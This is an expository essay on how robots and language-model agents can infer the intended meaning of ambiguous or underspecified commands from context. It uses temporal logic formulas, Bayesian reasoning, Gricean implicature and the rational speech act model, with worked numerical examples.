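# Resolving ambiguous instructions from context without asking the user

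## Ambiguous instructions and the evidence that can settle them

An instruction such as "Check the kitchen and the bedroom" has several possible meanings, and the person who gives it usually expects the listener to find the right one without asking. Human listeners do this using evidence outside the sentence, such as what is in the room, what happened earlier, and what the speaker could have said but didn't. Designers of household robots, language-model agents, and programs that translate English into formal logic want their systems to do the same.

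Suppose the owner of a household robot says the sentence as she leaves by the front door. It has at least three *readings*, which are possible meanings precise enough for a machine to carry out or for someone to write as a formula.

She may want the robot to look into both rooms in whatever order is convenient. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for conditions over time, has an operator F, "eventually", for this. F x holds if x is true at least once, now or later. With k for "the robot is in the kitchen", b for "the robot is in the bedroom" and ∧ for "and", the reading is

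F k ∧ F b

She may want the kitchen first, perhaps because she isn't sure about the stove. That takes the operator U, "until": x U y holds if y becomes true at some point and x stays true up to then. With ¬ for "not", the reading is

F b ∧ (¬b U k)

The robot must get to the bedroom, and must stay out of it until it has been in the kitchen.

Or she is leaving for a fortnight and wants the robot to keep going round. G, "always", covers this: G x holds if x is true at every moment from now on. G F k then means that at every moment another visit to the kitchen still lies ahead, and the reading is

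G F k ∧ G F b

(Taken strictly, this keeps the robot on patrol after she comes home as well. A full specification would need a further clause.)

The formulas accept different behaviour:

| What the robot does | Either order | Kitchen first | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, kitchen, back to its dock | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Kitchen, bedroom, back to its dock | accepts | accepts | rejects |
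| Kitchen, bedroom, and round again without end | accepts | accepts | accepts |

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang et al., 2023) includes all three patterns in its catalogue for commands to mobile robots. It also includes a fourth, F(k ∧ F b), which requires a visit to the bedroom after the kitchen but allows an earlier one too. A robot that goes to the bedroom, then the kitchen, then the bedroom again satisfies this formula but violates the kitchen-first formula above. Most people who want "the kitchen first" have probably never decided whether the robot may visit the bedroom beforehand.

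### Why a person hears one meaning and a translator has to choose

A human house-sitter would not notice any of this. If the owner was holding a suitcase, he would hear a request for regular rounds, and if she was sniffing the air, he would go straight to the stove. Long sentences take effort, so speakers leave out what they expect the listener to supply from context. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Can you hold that door?" Everyone knows the speaker means the door she is walking towards and not the one she has just passed, although nothing in the sentence distinguishes them.

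Human listeners often make mistakes, though. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports human results on HandMeThat, a benchmark of household requests. People succeeded in 80% of the tasks where the requester's earlier actions reveal what she wants, but in only 40% of those that also require reasoning about her wording and 30% of those that the available information cannot settle. People may well do better in a real home, because the benchmark describes the household in text and its requests follow a model of how speakers save effort.

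A formula like the ones above is a *formal specification*, which states the task in a logic, a program or a reward function that a machine can optimise or check. It is useful because it has exactly one meaning, and planning software can use it with a map to compute a route that provably satisfies it. But having one meaning also forces a decision about anything the English left open. Someone who says "and" in English may not have thought about the order of the rooms. Translating the instruction as F k ∧ F b settles the question by permitting either order.

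Lang2LTL, Liu and colleagues' translator, resolves the ambiguity using training data that gives each command one correct formula. In their examples, a command to go to one restaurant "and" another allows either order, while commands for stricter patterns state the restrictions explicitly ("in that exact order without repetitions"). This convention is sensible for a dataset, but we can't assume that the woman at the front door follows it.

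Writing the formula by hand doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people with some training in LTL to turn English sentences into formulas. Two groups of students got 47% wrong, and a group of researchers got 28% wrong. Most of the errors were misunderstandings of the logic, but some came from the English. "Blue will turn on", about a panel of lights, was supposed to mean that blue is lit now or later, but some students reasonably wrote that it is off now and lit later. "Until" also caused trouble when students explained formulas in English. In ordinary speech, "stay out of the bedroom until you've been in the kitchen" doesn't mean that you will ever visit the kitchen. The operator U requires the visit, which half of one class and nine of the eleven students in a later round missed. The software downstream doesn't catch such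 errors, because it applies whatever formula it receives.

### Ambiguous and underspecified

An instruction is *ambiguous* when its words support two or more definite meanings. It is *underspecified* when its words leave out something the agent must settle before acting.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, criticize many robotics papers for treating missing information as ambiguity. They also separate ambiguity from vagueness, as in "Clean this table thoroughly", where "thoroughly" has no sharp boundary however many tables there are. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, calls "Put a bolt in tray 1" ambiguous in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt, but by the definitions above it is underspecified. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks, counts an instruction as ambiguous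 if some step of the plan allows more than one choice given the state of the surroundings, so "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous only if there are several cups in the room. Under this definition, ambiguity also depends on how much the listener knows, which is partly why the dataset deliberately ignores earlier sessions with the same person. A robot that remembered those sessions might already know which cup she likes.

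*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification more strictly, as a gap that makes the task unsolvable until someone fills it, and tests for it by experiment. The researchers cut pieces of information out of complete task descriptions for office agents and ran the agents on what was left. Of the 233 resulting tasks, agents failed 146 every time, had mixed results on 54, and reliably worked out the missing piece in 15. The remaining 18 had turned into different tasks. The 15 successes are weak evidence about everyday instructions, because the procedure favoured pieces that were critical and hard to guess. A more informative side finding is that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file", whereas they sometimes noticed the gap when the detail was deleted completely. Vague phrases are therefore more likely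 to cause silent misspecification, in which a wrong reading becomes the goal with no record that anyone chose it.

The distinction matters less for the calculation that follows, because each way of filling a gap gives one definite meaning and so counts as a reading.

### The rule

Let r be a reading, u the utterance (the words the person used), s the state of the surroundings and h the history: earlier actions, instructions and corrections. Then Bayes' rule gives

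P(r | u, s, h) ∝ P(u | r, s, h) × P(r | s, h)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of the reading given all the evidence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each reading's product on the right by the total across all readings gives probabilities that sum to one.

The first factor is the probability that a person who wanted r in this situation would have used these words. It comes from reasoning about the speaker, including what she would have said if she had wanted something else. Reasoning about those alternatives is the basis of implicature, which is meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. The second factor is how likely r was before she spoke, which comes mainly from the surroundings, her habits and what has happened so far.

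Invented numbers for the woman at the door illustrate both. She has a suitcase, which makes patrolling the most likely wish. But someone who wanted a patrol would more often say "keep an eye on", and someone who wanted the kitchen first would usually add "then".

| Reading | P(r \| s, h) | P(u \| r, s, h) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either order | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Kitchen first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
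| Patrol | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The suitcase made patrolling twice as likely as a single look in either order, and her choice of words reverses that. (The third column need not sum to one. It gives the chance of the same sentence under three different wishes.)

State and history also affect the first factor, P(u | r), because they change what people bother to say. If the owner explained at length on her last two trips that she wanted regular rounds, she can be brief this time, and the chance that she would use the short sentence for a patrol might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. If nothing else changes, the probability of patrolling becomes 0.64 and that of "either order" falls to 0.32. A system that estimates P(u | r) once, for all situations, will miss this change.

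Wan and colleagues describe a scene in which both factors apply to one request. A woman who is tidying up has put several books into a box, and says to the robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Her earlier actions make a book the likely object, which is the second factor. If there are also books all over the room, the only coat is on the sofa, and both would be useful to her, then she would not need to mention the sofa to ask for the coat. Her mentioning it therefore counts in favour of a book, through the first factor.

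Zhi-Xuan and colleagues implemented a version of the rule in CLIPS, an assistant for simulated worlds. It starts with every goal equally likely. For each step the person takes, it multiplies a goal's weight by the probability that someone with a plan for that goal would take that step; these terms together serve as P(r | s, h). When the person speaks, CLIPS multiplies by the probability of the words given the current state and the plan. It assumes the speaker picks a few salient actions from the next part of her plan and puts them into words. A language model estimates how probable the observed wording is for those actions.

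The rule can only compare readings that are on the list, so if nobody thought to include patrolling, a suitcase cannot lead the robot to patrol. The posterior is also only as accurate as the two estimates that go into it, and nobody can look up either one.

### What the system hands over

Systems differ in what they produce at the end, and much confusion in comparing them comes from there.

Some systems return only one reading. Lang2LTL does this, and so, in effect, do language models in most conversations. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), models often answer under one interpretation without acknowledging that there were others. In the example above, such a system would return F k ∧ F b and omit the 0.38 for patrolling.

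Others return a set of readings with weights. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator for a relative of LTL that adds time limits. In the test sentence "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the ban on A may cover only the trip to C or the whole task, so a vehicle that reaches B by driving through A satisfies one formula and violates the other. The translator keeps several grammatical analyses of the sentence, turns each into a formula, merges duplicates and scores each remaining formula. The scores measure only how well the sentence's grammar supports each reading. They don't depend on the surroundings or the history, so even after normalisation they are not the posterior of the rule above.

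A set of candidate readings can also come without weights. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) order candidate formulas by logical strength and look for the weakest ones that still guarantee what the statement demands. Experts judged their selections safe for all 20 security requirements from Amazon's cloud service. A majority vote among the candidates was unsafe for a quarter of those requirements, so the most popular reading may be too lax to enforce. In a further 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe selections of their own, which they call a lower bound.

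Still other systems return an action. CLIPS doesn't have to choose a single goal, because it takes the step with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it has not ruled out. The robot in the hallway could use the same method. If needless rounds have a cost of 1 and a missed fortnight of rounds has a cost of 10, the expected cost is 0.62 for patrolling and 3.75 for looking once, so the robot should patrol even though that is the less probable reading. If it starts the patrol in the kitchen, it satisfies all three formulas at once.

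### Doing without a question

Some designers require a system to ask the user rather than infer what an instruction leaves out. When an action or location is missing, a household robot that runs *CIRRA* (2026) offers the user a choice of candidates. Asking can help substantially. Pu and colleagues tested five models on a set of tasks from which they had removed a single piece of information. Given three attempts, the models succeeded on 45% to 61% of the tasks, and the option to ask a simulated user added between 11 and 32 percentage points.

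But the owner may be unreachable, on a plane for example. Even when she can be reached, asking has drawbacks. Pu and colleagues list three for someone supervising a long task: a question interrupts her, it halts the work until she replies, and too many questions reduce her confidence in the agent. An agent that takes hundreds of steps could find something to ask about at many of them.

Derner's robot controller chooses between executing an instruction, asking about it and refusing it, based on the loss the operator sets for each mistake. The default losses are 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one, 4 for refusing a clear one and 3 for refusing an ambiguous one. Let p be the probability that the instruction is clear, and suppose that it is otherwise ambiguous. Executing then has an expected loss of 5(1 − p) and asking has an expected loss of p, so the robot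 should execute only if p exceeds 5/6. If the robot can't ask, its alternative is to refuse, which has an expected loss of 4p + 3(1 − p), so it should execute whenever p exceeds 1/3. These losses are one operator's preferences, and other values would move both thresholds. But with these values, a robot that can't reach its owner should execute instructions with p between 1/3 and 5/6, which it would otherwise ask about.

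## Gricean reasoning about commands

The first factor in Bayes' rule, P(u | r, s, h), depends on why a person would pick these words over others. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the classic account of how listeners reason about this, without using probabilities. People who talk to each other usually share some purpose, and Grice thought that they therefore expect each other to say what the purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He called this the cooperative principle. He sorted the more specific expectations, his maxims, under four headings:

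- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Speakers often seem to break a maxim, and the listener learns something by working out why. One of Grice's examples is a tutor's reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The tutor praises the pupil's English and regular attendance but leaves out his ability in philosophy, which is what the reader needs to know about. The tutor knows the pupil's work, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission, and he wouldn't have written at all if he were unwilling to help. The remaining explanation is that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and doesn't want to write it down. He also expects the reader to work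 this out. Grice calls what the tutor conveys this way an implicature.

Gricean reasoning relies on an alternative utterance, something the speaker could have said but didn't. *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2014) describes a scene with two green objects, a ball and something with an odd shape that is hard to describe. If someone says the object she saw is green, listeners pick the odd one, because she could have called the other one a "ball". Bergen et al. choose the alternatives case by case, as most work in the field does, and offer no general theory of which unsaid sentences count as alternatives.

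An implicature is cancellable, which means that the speaker can take it back without contradicting herself. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give the example "Some of the students passed the exam; indeed, all of them did." The first half suggests that some students failed, and the second half withdraws the suggestion. Nobody can continue "All of the students passed" with "indeed, some failed", because that conflicts with the literal meaning. Context can cancel an implicature too, for example if everyone knows that the speaker has promised not to reveal the results. (Whether language models also drop the inference is a question for experiments.)

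The test separates what the words mean from what the listener inferred. It doesn't show that the inference was wrong, since the tutor did want to convey his low opinion of his pupil. Applying the test to a command also requires checking whether the second sentence clarifies the first or replaces it, because a person who gives an order can revoke it. For example, "Wash the cups. No, leave them" withdraws a literal demand.

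A woman at the front door who says "Check the kitchen and the bedroom" may be implying that she wants the kitchen checked first. This implicature would come from the maxim of Manner, if orderly speakers list things in the order they want them done. The order isn't part of the literal meaning, because she could add "in either order" without contradicting herself.

### From statements to commands

A command is neither true nor false, so the maxim of Quality can't apply to it as it stands. Grice said that his maxims, which he had written for the exchange of information, were too narrow and needed generalizing to cover directing other people's actions. He didn't do this in the essay, but his comparisons with practical work come close, and they describe expectations that a household robot's owner also has. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects her helper to hand her four, not two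 or six. A cook mixing ingredients has no use for an oven cloth yet, and she expects her helper to be reasonably quick.

Compliance is the obvious replacement for truth. Aloni and Ciardelli start from this idea in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, but go on to reject it as incomplete. On this view, the meaning of a command is the set of behaviors that comply with it. An LTL formula similarly accepts some runs of the robot and rejects others. A command is then stronger if fewer runs comply with it. For Quantity, Starr (2020) considers the rule that speakers should be as specific as possible given their aims in the conversation (*A preference semantics for imperatives*). The counterpart of Quality is probably that the speaker wants the thing done and thinks it can still be done. Starr points out that it is odd to say "The door is open. Open the door!"

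With these changes, listeners can reason about alternative commands, but this reasoning supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If a speaker could easily have demanded x and didn't, the listener may conclude that she doesn't demand x, but not that she forbids it, which is a much stronger claim.

Statements have the same gap. Someone who says she saw some of your children today probably doesn't believe that she saw them all, but it doesn't follow that she believes she missed one. Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, closes the gap by assuming that the speaker has a definite opinion. For a command, the corresponding assumption is that the speaker has a definite preference about x. This assumption is riskier, because people have no preference about most of the things a robot could do while carrying out an order.

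### "Or" heard as "not both"

Suppose a parent says, "Take out the trash or wash the dishes!" With t for taking out the trash, d for washing the dishes and ∨ for an "or" that allows both, the literal formula is

F t ∨ F d

A listener who hears "not both" strengthens it to

(F t ∨ F d) ∧ ¬(F t ∧ F d)

The Gricean argument for the addition is that a parent who wanted both chores done would have said "and". But this only shows that the parent doesn't demand both. Starr observes of this same command that a child who does both chores hasn't violated it. Aloni and Ciardelli likewise take "Call Alf, or call Bea" to leave open whether the listener may call both.

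Sometimes the ban on doing both is right. If an owner tells the robot to give the dog the tablet or the drops, and either one is a full dose, giving both could poison the dog. Here the speaker does have a preference, and the listener knows it from general knowledge of medicine. Even so, the strengthened formula is wrong, because F has no time limit. Under the formula, a robot that gives the tablet today can never give the drops, but the ban should expire when the next dose is due.

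When a user asks for one chore or another, doing both is at worst unnecessary work, which a planner can represent as a small penalty. Grice's example of someone mending a car, who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four rather than two or six, is therefore a better guide to this instruction than a ban on doing both.

### "When" heard as "only when"

Geis and Zwicky (1971) noticed that people tend to hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" as also meaning that there will be no money without the mowing. They called this conditional perfection. Commands with "when" can have the same effect. The literal formula for "When the alarm sounds, go to the exit" is

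G(alarm → F exit)

where → means "if … then". Whenever the alarm is sounding, the robot must be at the exit then or at some later time. A listener who hears "only then" adds a conjunct:

G(alarm → F exit) ∧ (¬exit W alarm)

W means "weak until", so x W y holds if x stays true until y becomes true, or forever if y never does. The robot must therefore stay away from the exit until the alarm sounds, or forever if it never sounds. If the formula used U instead of W, it would require the alarm to sound, and a planner could satisfy it by sending the robot to press the alarm button.

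Now suppose that a courier leaves a parcel at the exit one quiet morning. The literal formula allows the robot to fetch it. The strengthened formula forbids this, although the owner was thinking about fires and has no objection to the errand. (The addition is also too weak for a real "only then". After the first alarm it no longer restricts anything.)

The evidence that listeners routinely draw the stronger conclusion is also weaker than the lawn example suggests. Von Fintel agrees with an early critic that a person who wants the five dollars could reasonably ask whether cleaning the garage would do instead. In another of his examples, an aunt promises a student five dollars for a B on the next history test, and the student obviously needn't avoid getting an A. Listeners can safely conclude only that the money isn't free, since otherwise the speaker wouldn't have attached a condition. For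 the alarm, the corresponding conclusion is that the instruction to go to the exit isn't unconditional. The literal formula already allows the robot to stay away when there is no alarm, so this weaker inference adds nothing to it.

Von Fintel thinks full perfection occurs when the sentence answers a question that calls for a complete list of conditions. If someone asks, "When should the robot go to the exit?", the answer "When the alarm sounds" suggests that there are no other occasions. If the question is "What should the robot do when the alarm sounds?", the answer "Go to the exit" doesn't suggest this. Often nobody asks either question aloud, and the listener has to guess which one the speaker had in mind.

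The list may also cover only one sort of condition. In von Fintel's example, a man wants to know whether calling a woman tonight would upset her, and the answer is that she'll be upset if he calls after midnight. He can conclude that calling earlier is fine, but she may still be upset if he insults her. Similarly, the owner may have listed every emergency that should send the robot to the exit without considering parcels. The strengthened formula can't distinguish emergencies from other reasons for going to the exit, because it refers only to the alarm and the robot's position.

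The listener can reach opposite conclusions depending on which alternative utterance he compares with the command. If the alternative is "When the alarm sounds or the doorbell rings, go to the exit", the speaker's failure to mention the doorbell suggests that the alarm is the only occasion for going. If it is "When and only when the alarm sounds, go to the exit", the missing "only" suggests that there are others. Von Fintel excludes the second comparison by adopting a rule from earlier linguists, under which "some" is compared with "all" but not with "some and not all". A program that generates its own alternatives would need a similar rule. Without one, it could justify either formula.

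Linguists still disagree about the mechanism of conditional perfection. *Conditional Perfection in promises and threats* (Zevakhina and Prigorkina, 2021) lists four approaches, including von Fintel's. *Towards an explanatory account of conditional perfection* (Nadathur, 2015) also identifies promises and threats as cases where perfection occurs. A promise or threat works as an incentive, which would fail if the reward or punishment came anyway. An instruction about alarms contains no incentive, so the lawn example is poor evidence for adding the ban.

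### "All the cups"

The owner nods at a table with six used cups on it and says, "Wash all the cups." There are twelve more in the cupboard and two in a box in the attic. Standard LTL has no way to say "all" about objects, so a translator writes one condition per cup. With w(1) for "the robot has washed cup 1" and so on, the literal formula is

F w(1) ∧ F w(2) ∧ … ∧ F w(20)

If cups 1 to 6 are the ones on the table, the formula she wants is

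F w(1) ∧ F w(2) ∧ … ∧ F w(6)

This formula is weaker than the literal one. The context has removed demands here, whereas in the first two cases the listener added some. A strengthened version would also say that the other fourteen cups stay unwashed:

F w(1) ∧ … ∧ F w(6) ∧ ¬F w(7) ∧ … ∧ ¬F w(20)

The owner has given no sign of wanting that.

The limit to six cups may not be an implicature. Grice counts which things a speaker refers to as part of what she says, so on his account the listener may settle which cups she means before any implicature arises. One could also argue that a speaker who meant the attic would have mentioned it, but the robot gets the same formula either way.

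The phrase "in view" causes more practical trouble. The robot may see a cup behind the kettle that the owner can't see. If it keeps updating the set as it works, it will open the cupboard to put away a clean cup and add the twelve cups inside to the set it has to wash. The translator should fix the set when the owner speaks, based as far as possible on what she can see from where she is standing.

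### Ross's paradox and free choice

Ross (1941) found that a command can logically imply another command that the speaker didn't give. "Post the letter" has the formula F p, and "Post the letter or burn it" has the formula F p ∨ F b. Every run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so the second follows logically from the first. Yet someone who tells a robot to post a letter hasn't told it to post or burn the letter, and a robot that acted on the second formula could burn it.

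Hare (1967) replied that the inference is valid and only sounds odd, like the step from "You posted the letter" to "You posted the letter or you burnt it". Grice's theory explains the oddity for statements. A speaker who knows which happened should say which, so "or" suggests that she doesn't know. She can cancel this suggestion. In an example Starr takes from Grice, a speaker says that the prize is in the garden or the attic, then adds that she knows which because she hid it.

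Starr argues that this defence fails for commands. The defence needs a version of Quantity that measures how accurate a command is, and the most natural measure is how well the command matches what the speaker requires and permits. By that measure, "Post it or burn it" is inaccurate if the speaker requires posting. Ross's inference, which Hare wanted to save, would then be invalid in a logic that preserves accuracy.

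The trouble comes from permission. "Post the letter or burn it" seems to let the listener choose, an effect that linguists call free choice. Aloni and Ciardelli build it into the meaning of the command. For them a command partly describes a set of options, the courses of action that are open to the listener. Every option must comply with the command, and the set must also include each of the named alternatives on its own. Their example has two people to call, which gives four courses of action:

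| Command | Alf only | Bea only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call Alf" | unsettled | closed | unsettled | closed |
| "Call Alf, or call Bea" | open | open | unsettled | closed |
| "Call Alf, or Bea, or both" | open | open | open | closed |

(In the first row, at least one of the two unsettled options must be open.) Calling only Bea is closed under "Call Alf" and open under "Call Alf, or call Bea". So the first command doesn't entail the second, and the two are incompatible.

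An LTL formula can't require that an option be open, because it accepts or rejects one run at a time. This matters when several people give orders. Aloni and Ciardelli discuss an example of Veltman's in which one doctor tells a patient to drink milk or apple juice and another tells him not to drink milk. The doctors seem to disagree, but the formula (F m ∨ F j) ∧ G ¬m is consistent, so a planner would serve apple juice without reporting a conflict.

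New facts can also remove an option without any disagreement. In Starr's version of the chores example, the child goes to take out the trash and finds that a brother did it last night, so the child now has to wash the dishes. A planner treats the brother's help the same way as the second doctor's order. A robot that serves a whole household therefore needs a record, separate from the formula, of the options each person granted.

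Linguists disagree about whether free choice, the inference that the listener may pick any of the options, is an implicature. "Don't post this letter or burn it" forbids both actions, and many linguists take the loss of free choice under negation as a sign of an implicature. Aloni and Ciardelli answer that their account also predicts this loss, and that free choice is hard to cancel, unlike most implicatures. If a grandmother says "Take any card!" and then "Don't you dare take the ace!" as the child gets up to pick one, she seems to be changing the offer.

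*Free choice and other reasons for disjunctions* argues that commands with "or" don't always grant a choice. The right alternative may depend on something other than the listener's preferences, as in "Take the stairs or the lift, depending on which is working". A robot's owner who says "Put it in the blue bin or the green bin" may not care which bin it uses, or she may assume that it knows which one is for paper.

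### Relevance theory

Many linguists have tried to reduce Grice's maxims to fewer principles. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, rely on a single principle of communication. Speakers claim their listeners' attention, so they imply that what they say is relevant enough to deserve it. Sperber and Wilson argue that this principle alone can explain how context and linguistic meaning interact. In their theory, an interpretation is more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes, and the listener accepts the first one that is relevant enough.

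This explains the cups well. The six on the table come to mind at once, and washing them is a sensible thing to ask for, so the listener settles on them without needing to consider what else the owner could have said. The theory is less useful to a programmer because it doesn't quantify effort or the value of a conclusion. Goodman and Frank, who favour a probabilistic version of Grice's reasoning, similarly complain that informal theories in general can predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

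### Adding what nobody said

One could object that a translator should not add constraints at all. The owner never told the robot to stay away from the exit, so if it refuses to fetch a parcel, nothing she said will explain the refusal. The planner gives the translator's guess the same force as her instruction. Grice accepted that implicatures can be indefinite, because the list of possible explanations for what a speaker said may be open-ended. In such cases, no single formula is the correct strengthening of the instruction.

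But the literal formula isn't what she meant either. G(alarm → F exit) has no deadline, so a robot satisfies it even if it hears the alarm on Monday, finishes the vacuuming and leaves on Thursday. In the cups example, the literal formula sends the robot to the attic. A translator that always translates literally is also choosing a reading, sometimes one that no speaker would intend.

The evidence is stronger for some adjustments than for others. A deadline for leaving the building or a limit of six cups concerns how to do what the owner asked for, and she almost certainly has a preference about that. "Not both" and "only then" forbid things she didn't mention, and her silence about x supports only ¬D(x). Inferring a ban therefore requires further evidence, such as the question she was answering or the danger of a double dose.

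Writing an implicature into the formula also makes it harder to cancel. In English, the owner can add "You can go there for parcels too" without seeming to contradict herself. But if the specification already contains ¬exit W alarm and she asks for a parcel before any alarm has sounded, the two requirements conflict and the planner finds no solution. The translator can avoid this by storing its additions separately from the literal formula and dropping any that conflict with a later instruction.

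## The rational speech act model

The rational speech act (RSA) model expresses Grice's reasoning as probabilities. Frank and Goodman published it in 2012 as a theory of how people play simple communication games, and engineers later adopted it for systems that follow instructions. Such a system can use it to compute P(u | r, s, h), the factor in Bayes' rule for which the example of the woman at the front door used invented values.

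An RSA model contains two listeners and a speaker. The literal listener, L0, knows what words conventionally mean but doesn't consider why anyone chose them. The speaker, S1, chooses her words by considering how L0 would interpret them. The pragmatic listener, L1, hears the words and works out what S1 probably wanted. A robot that uses the model acts as L1 and simulates the other two.

### The formulas

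As before, r is a reading and u an utterance. Let m(u, r) be 1 if the literal meaning of u allows r, and 0 if it doesn't. The literal listener crosses out the readings that the words don't allow and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

L0(r | u) ∝ m(u, r) × P(r)

The speaker knows which reading she wants. She prefers words that make L0 confident of it and that take little effort:

S1(u | r) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(r | u) − c(u)])

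Here c(u) is the cost of the utterance, which usually grows with its length. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably she picks the best words. If α is close to 0, she picks almost at random among the utterances that fit her reading, and if it is large, she nearly always picks the best one. The right side equals (L0(r | u) × e^(−c(u))) raised to the power α, which is easier to calculate. To turn these values into probabilities, the robot divides each by the total over everything she could have said, so it needs a list of alternative utterances.

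The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L1(r | u) ∝ S1(u | r) × P(r)

The formulas leave out the surroundings s and the history h for brevity, but P(r) still depends on both.

Three of Grice's four maxims have a counterpart in the model. The logarithm favors informative words, as Quantity does, and the cost term favors brevity, which is part of Manner. In keeping with Quality, S1 never uses words whose literal meaning excludes what she wants, because L0 would give her reading a probability of zero. The basic model has no separate term for Relation, though Goodman and Frank describe an extension in which the speaker is informative only about the current topic.

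### "Bring the blue one"

A table holds a blue cup, a blue bowl and a green cup. The owner wants one of them, and each is equally likely. She may name one colour or one kind of object, no word costs anything, and she says, "Bring the blue one." The literal listener would interpret the four possible words like this:

| Word | Blue cup | Blue bowl | Green cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
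| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "cup" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "bowl" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No single word identifies the blue cup. "Blue" and "cup" each leave L0 with two candidates, so a speaker who wants the blue cup says "blue" half the time, whatever α is. A speaker who wants the bowl can identify it by saying "bowl". At α = 1 she says "blue" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, and at higher values she says it less often. The pragmatic listener compares the two:

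| α | S1("blue" \| blue cup) | S1("blue" \| blue bowl) | L1(blue cup \| "blue") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

For any α, the last column is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3). It is close to 0.5 when α is near zero and approaches 1 as α grows.

### Confidence from an assumption

In every row, the robot sees the same table and hears the same words. Its confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.89 only because it assumes a more careful speaker. If its designer lets it act without further checks when its confidence is above 0.85, the choice of α determines whether it fetches the cup or checks first.

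Researchers can estimate α by recording what people say in a given task, but the estimate describes only those people in that task. An owner who talks to the robot while on the phone may choose her words much less carefully.

Further rounds of reasoning have a similar effect. A second speaker could plan her words for L1 instead of L0, and another listener could reason about her. In this scene, the extra round raises the probability of the blue cup from 0.60 to 0.64 at α = 1, and from 0.89 to more than 0.999 at α = 4. People don't seem to reason this deeply very often. In most of the experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants did no better than chance when the answer required deeper reasoning, although a later study found signs of it in about 15% of participants.

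The basic model has better support. In Frank and Goodman's original experiments, participants looked at a few geometric shapes and divided $100 in bets among the possible answers. The researchers separately collected bets on what a speaker would say, bets on which shape a speaker meant, and people's prior expectations. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. But these games restrict what the speaker can say, and when people can speak freely, they often say more than the model predicts. Goodman and Frank describe a scene with three faces, where one has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. "Glasses" should be enough to indicate the second face, yet helpful speakers often say "glasses and no hat".

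### What the speaker thinks the listener knows

Suppose the owner is holding a pan of soup, which makes the bowl three times as likely as either cup. The prior is then 0.6 for the bowl and 0.2 for each cup. How the robot should use this prior depends on whether the owner expects the robot to have noticed the soup.

| Probability of the blue cup | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't expect the robot to know about the soup | 0.33 | 0.74 |
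| She expects the robot to know | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In the first row, she plans for an L0 that gives the blue objects equal probability, and only L1 takes the soup into account. With a large α, her choice of words affects the interpretation more than the soup does. In the second row, L0 gives the bowl more probability than the cup. This makes "blue" a better way to ask for the bowl than for the cup, so a large α increases the soup's effect.

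The standard formulas correspond to the second row because they use the same P(r) in both listeners. Bergen and colleagues explicitly assume that speaker and listener share the prior and that each knows the other does. A robot often has information its owner doesn't know about, such as a camera image of another room. It should leave that information out of L0 and use it only in L1.

### The list of alternatives

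The robot's answer also depends on which other utterances it considers. These are the results for the original table, without the soup:

| What the owner could have said | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "blue", "green", "cup", "bowl" | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| The same words without "bowl" | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All four words, and free two-word descriptions such as "blue cup" | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| The same, but the second word costs 1 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

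If the speaker can't use the word "bowl", the robot prefers the bowl instead, because a speaker who wants it has to say "blue", whereas one who wants the blue cup could also have said "cup". The word might be unavailable because the owner doesn't know what to call the object, say if it is halfway between a bowl and a dish. Giving "bowl" a high cost has a similar effect. At a cost of log 2, or about 0.69, the robot has no preference at any value of α, and above that it prefers the bowl.

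The two-word descriptions are probably the most realistic addition, since a real owner could say "the blue cup". If the model doesn't penalize their extra length, adding them removes most of the extra confidence at α = 4. A speaker that careful would have used a full description for either object, so her not using one is only weak evidence of which object she wanted.

### The symmetry problem

Linguists call it the symmetry problem when two alternatives support opposite conclusions, as they did for the alarm instruction. If a speaker says "Some of the students passed", the omission of "all" suggests that not all passed, but the omission of "some but not all" suggests that all did. If the list of alternatives includes all three sentences at equal cost and both situations are equally likely, the two inferences cancel and L1 still assigns each situation a probability of 0.5.

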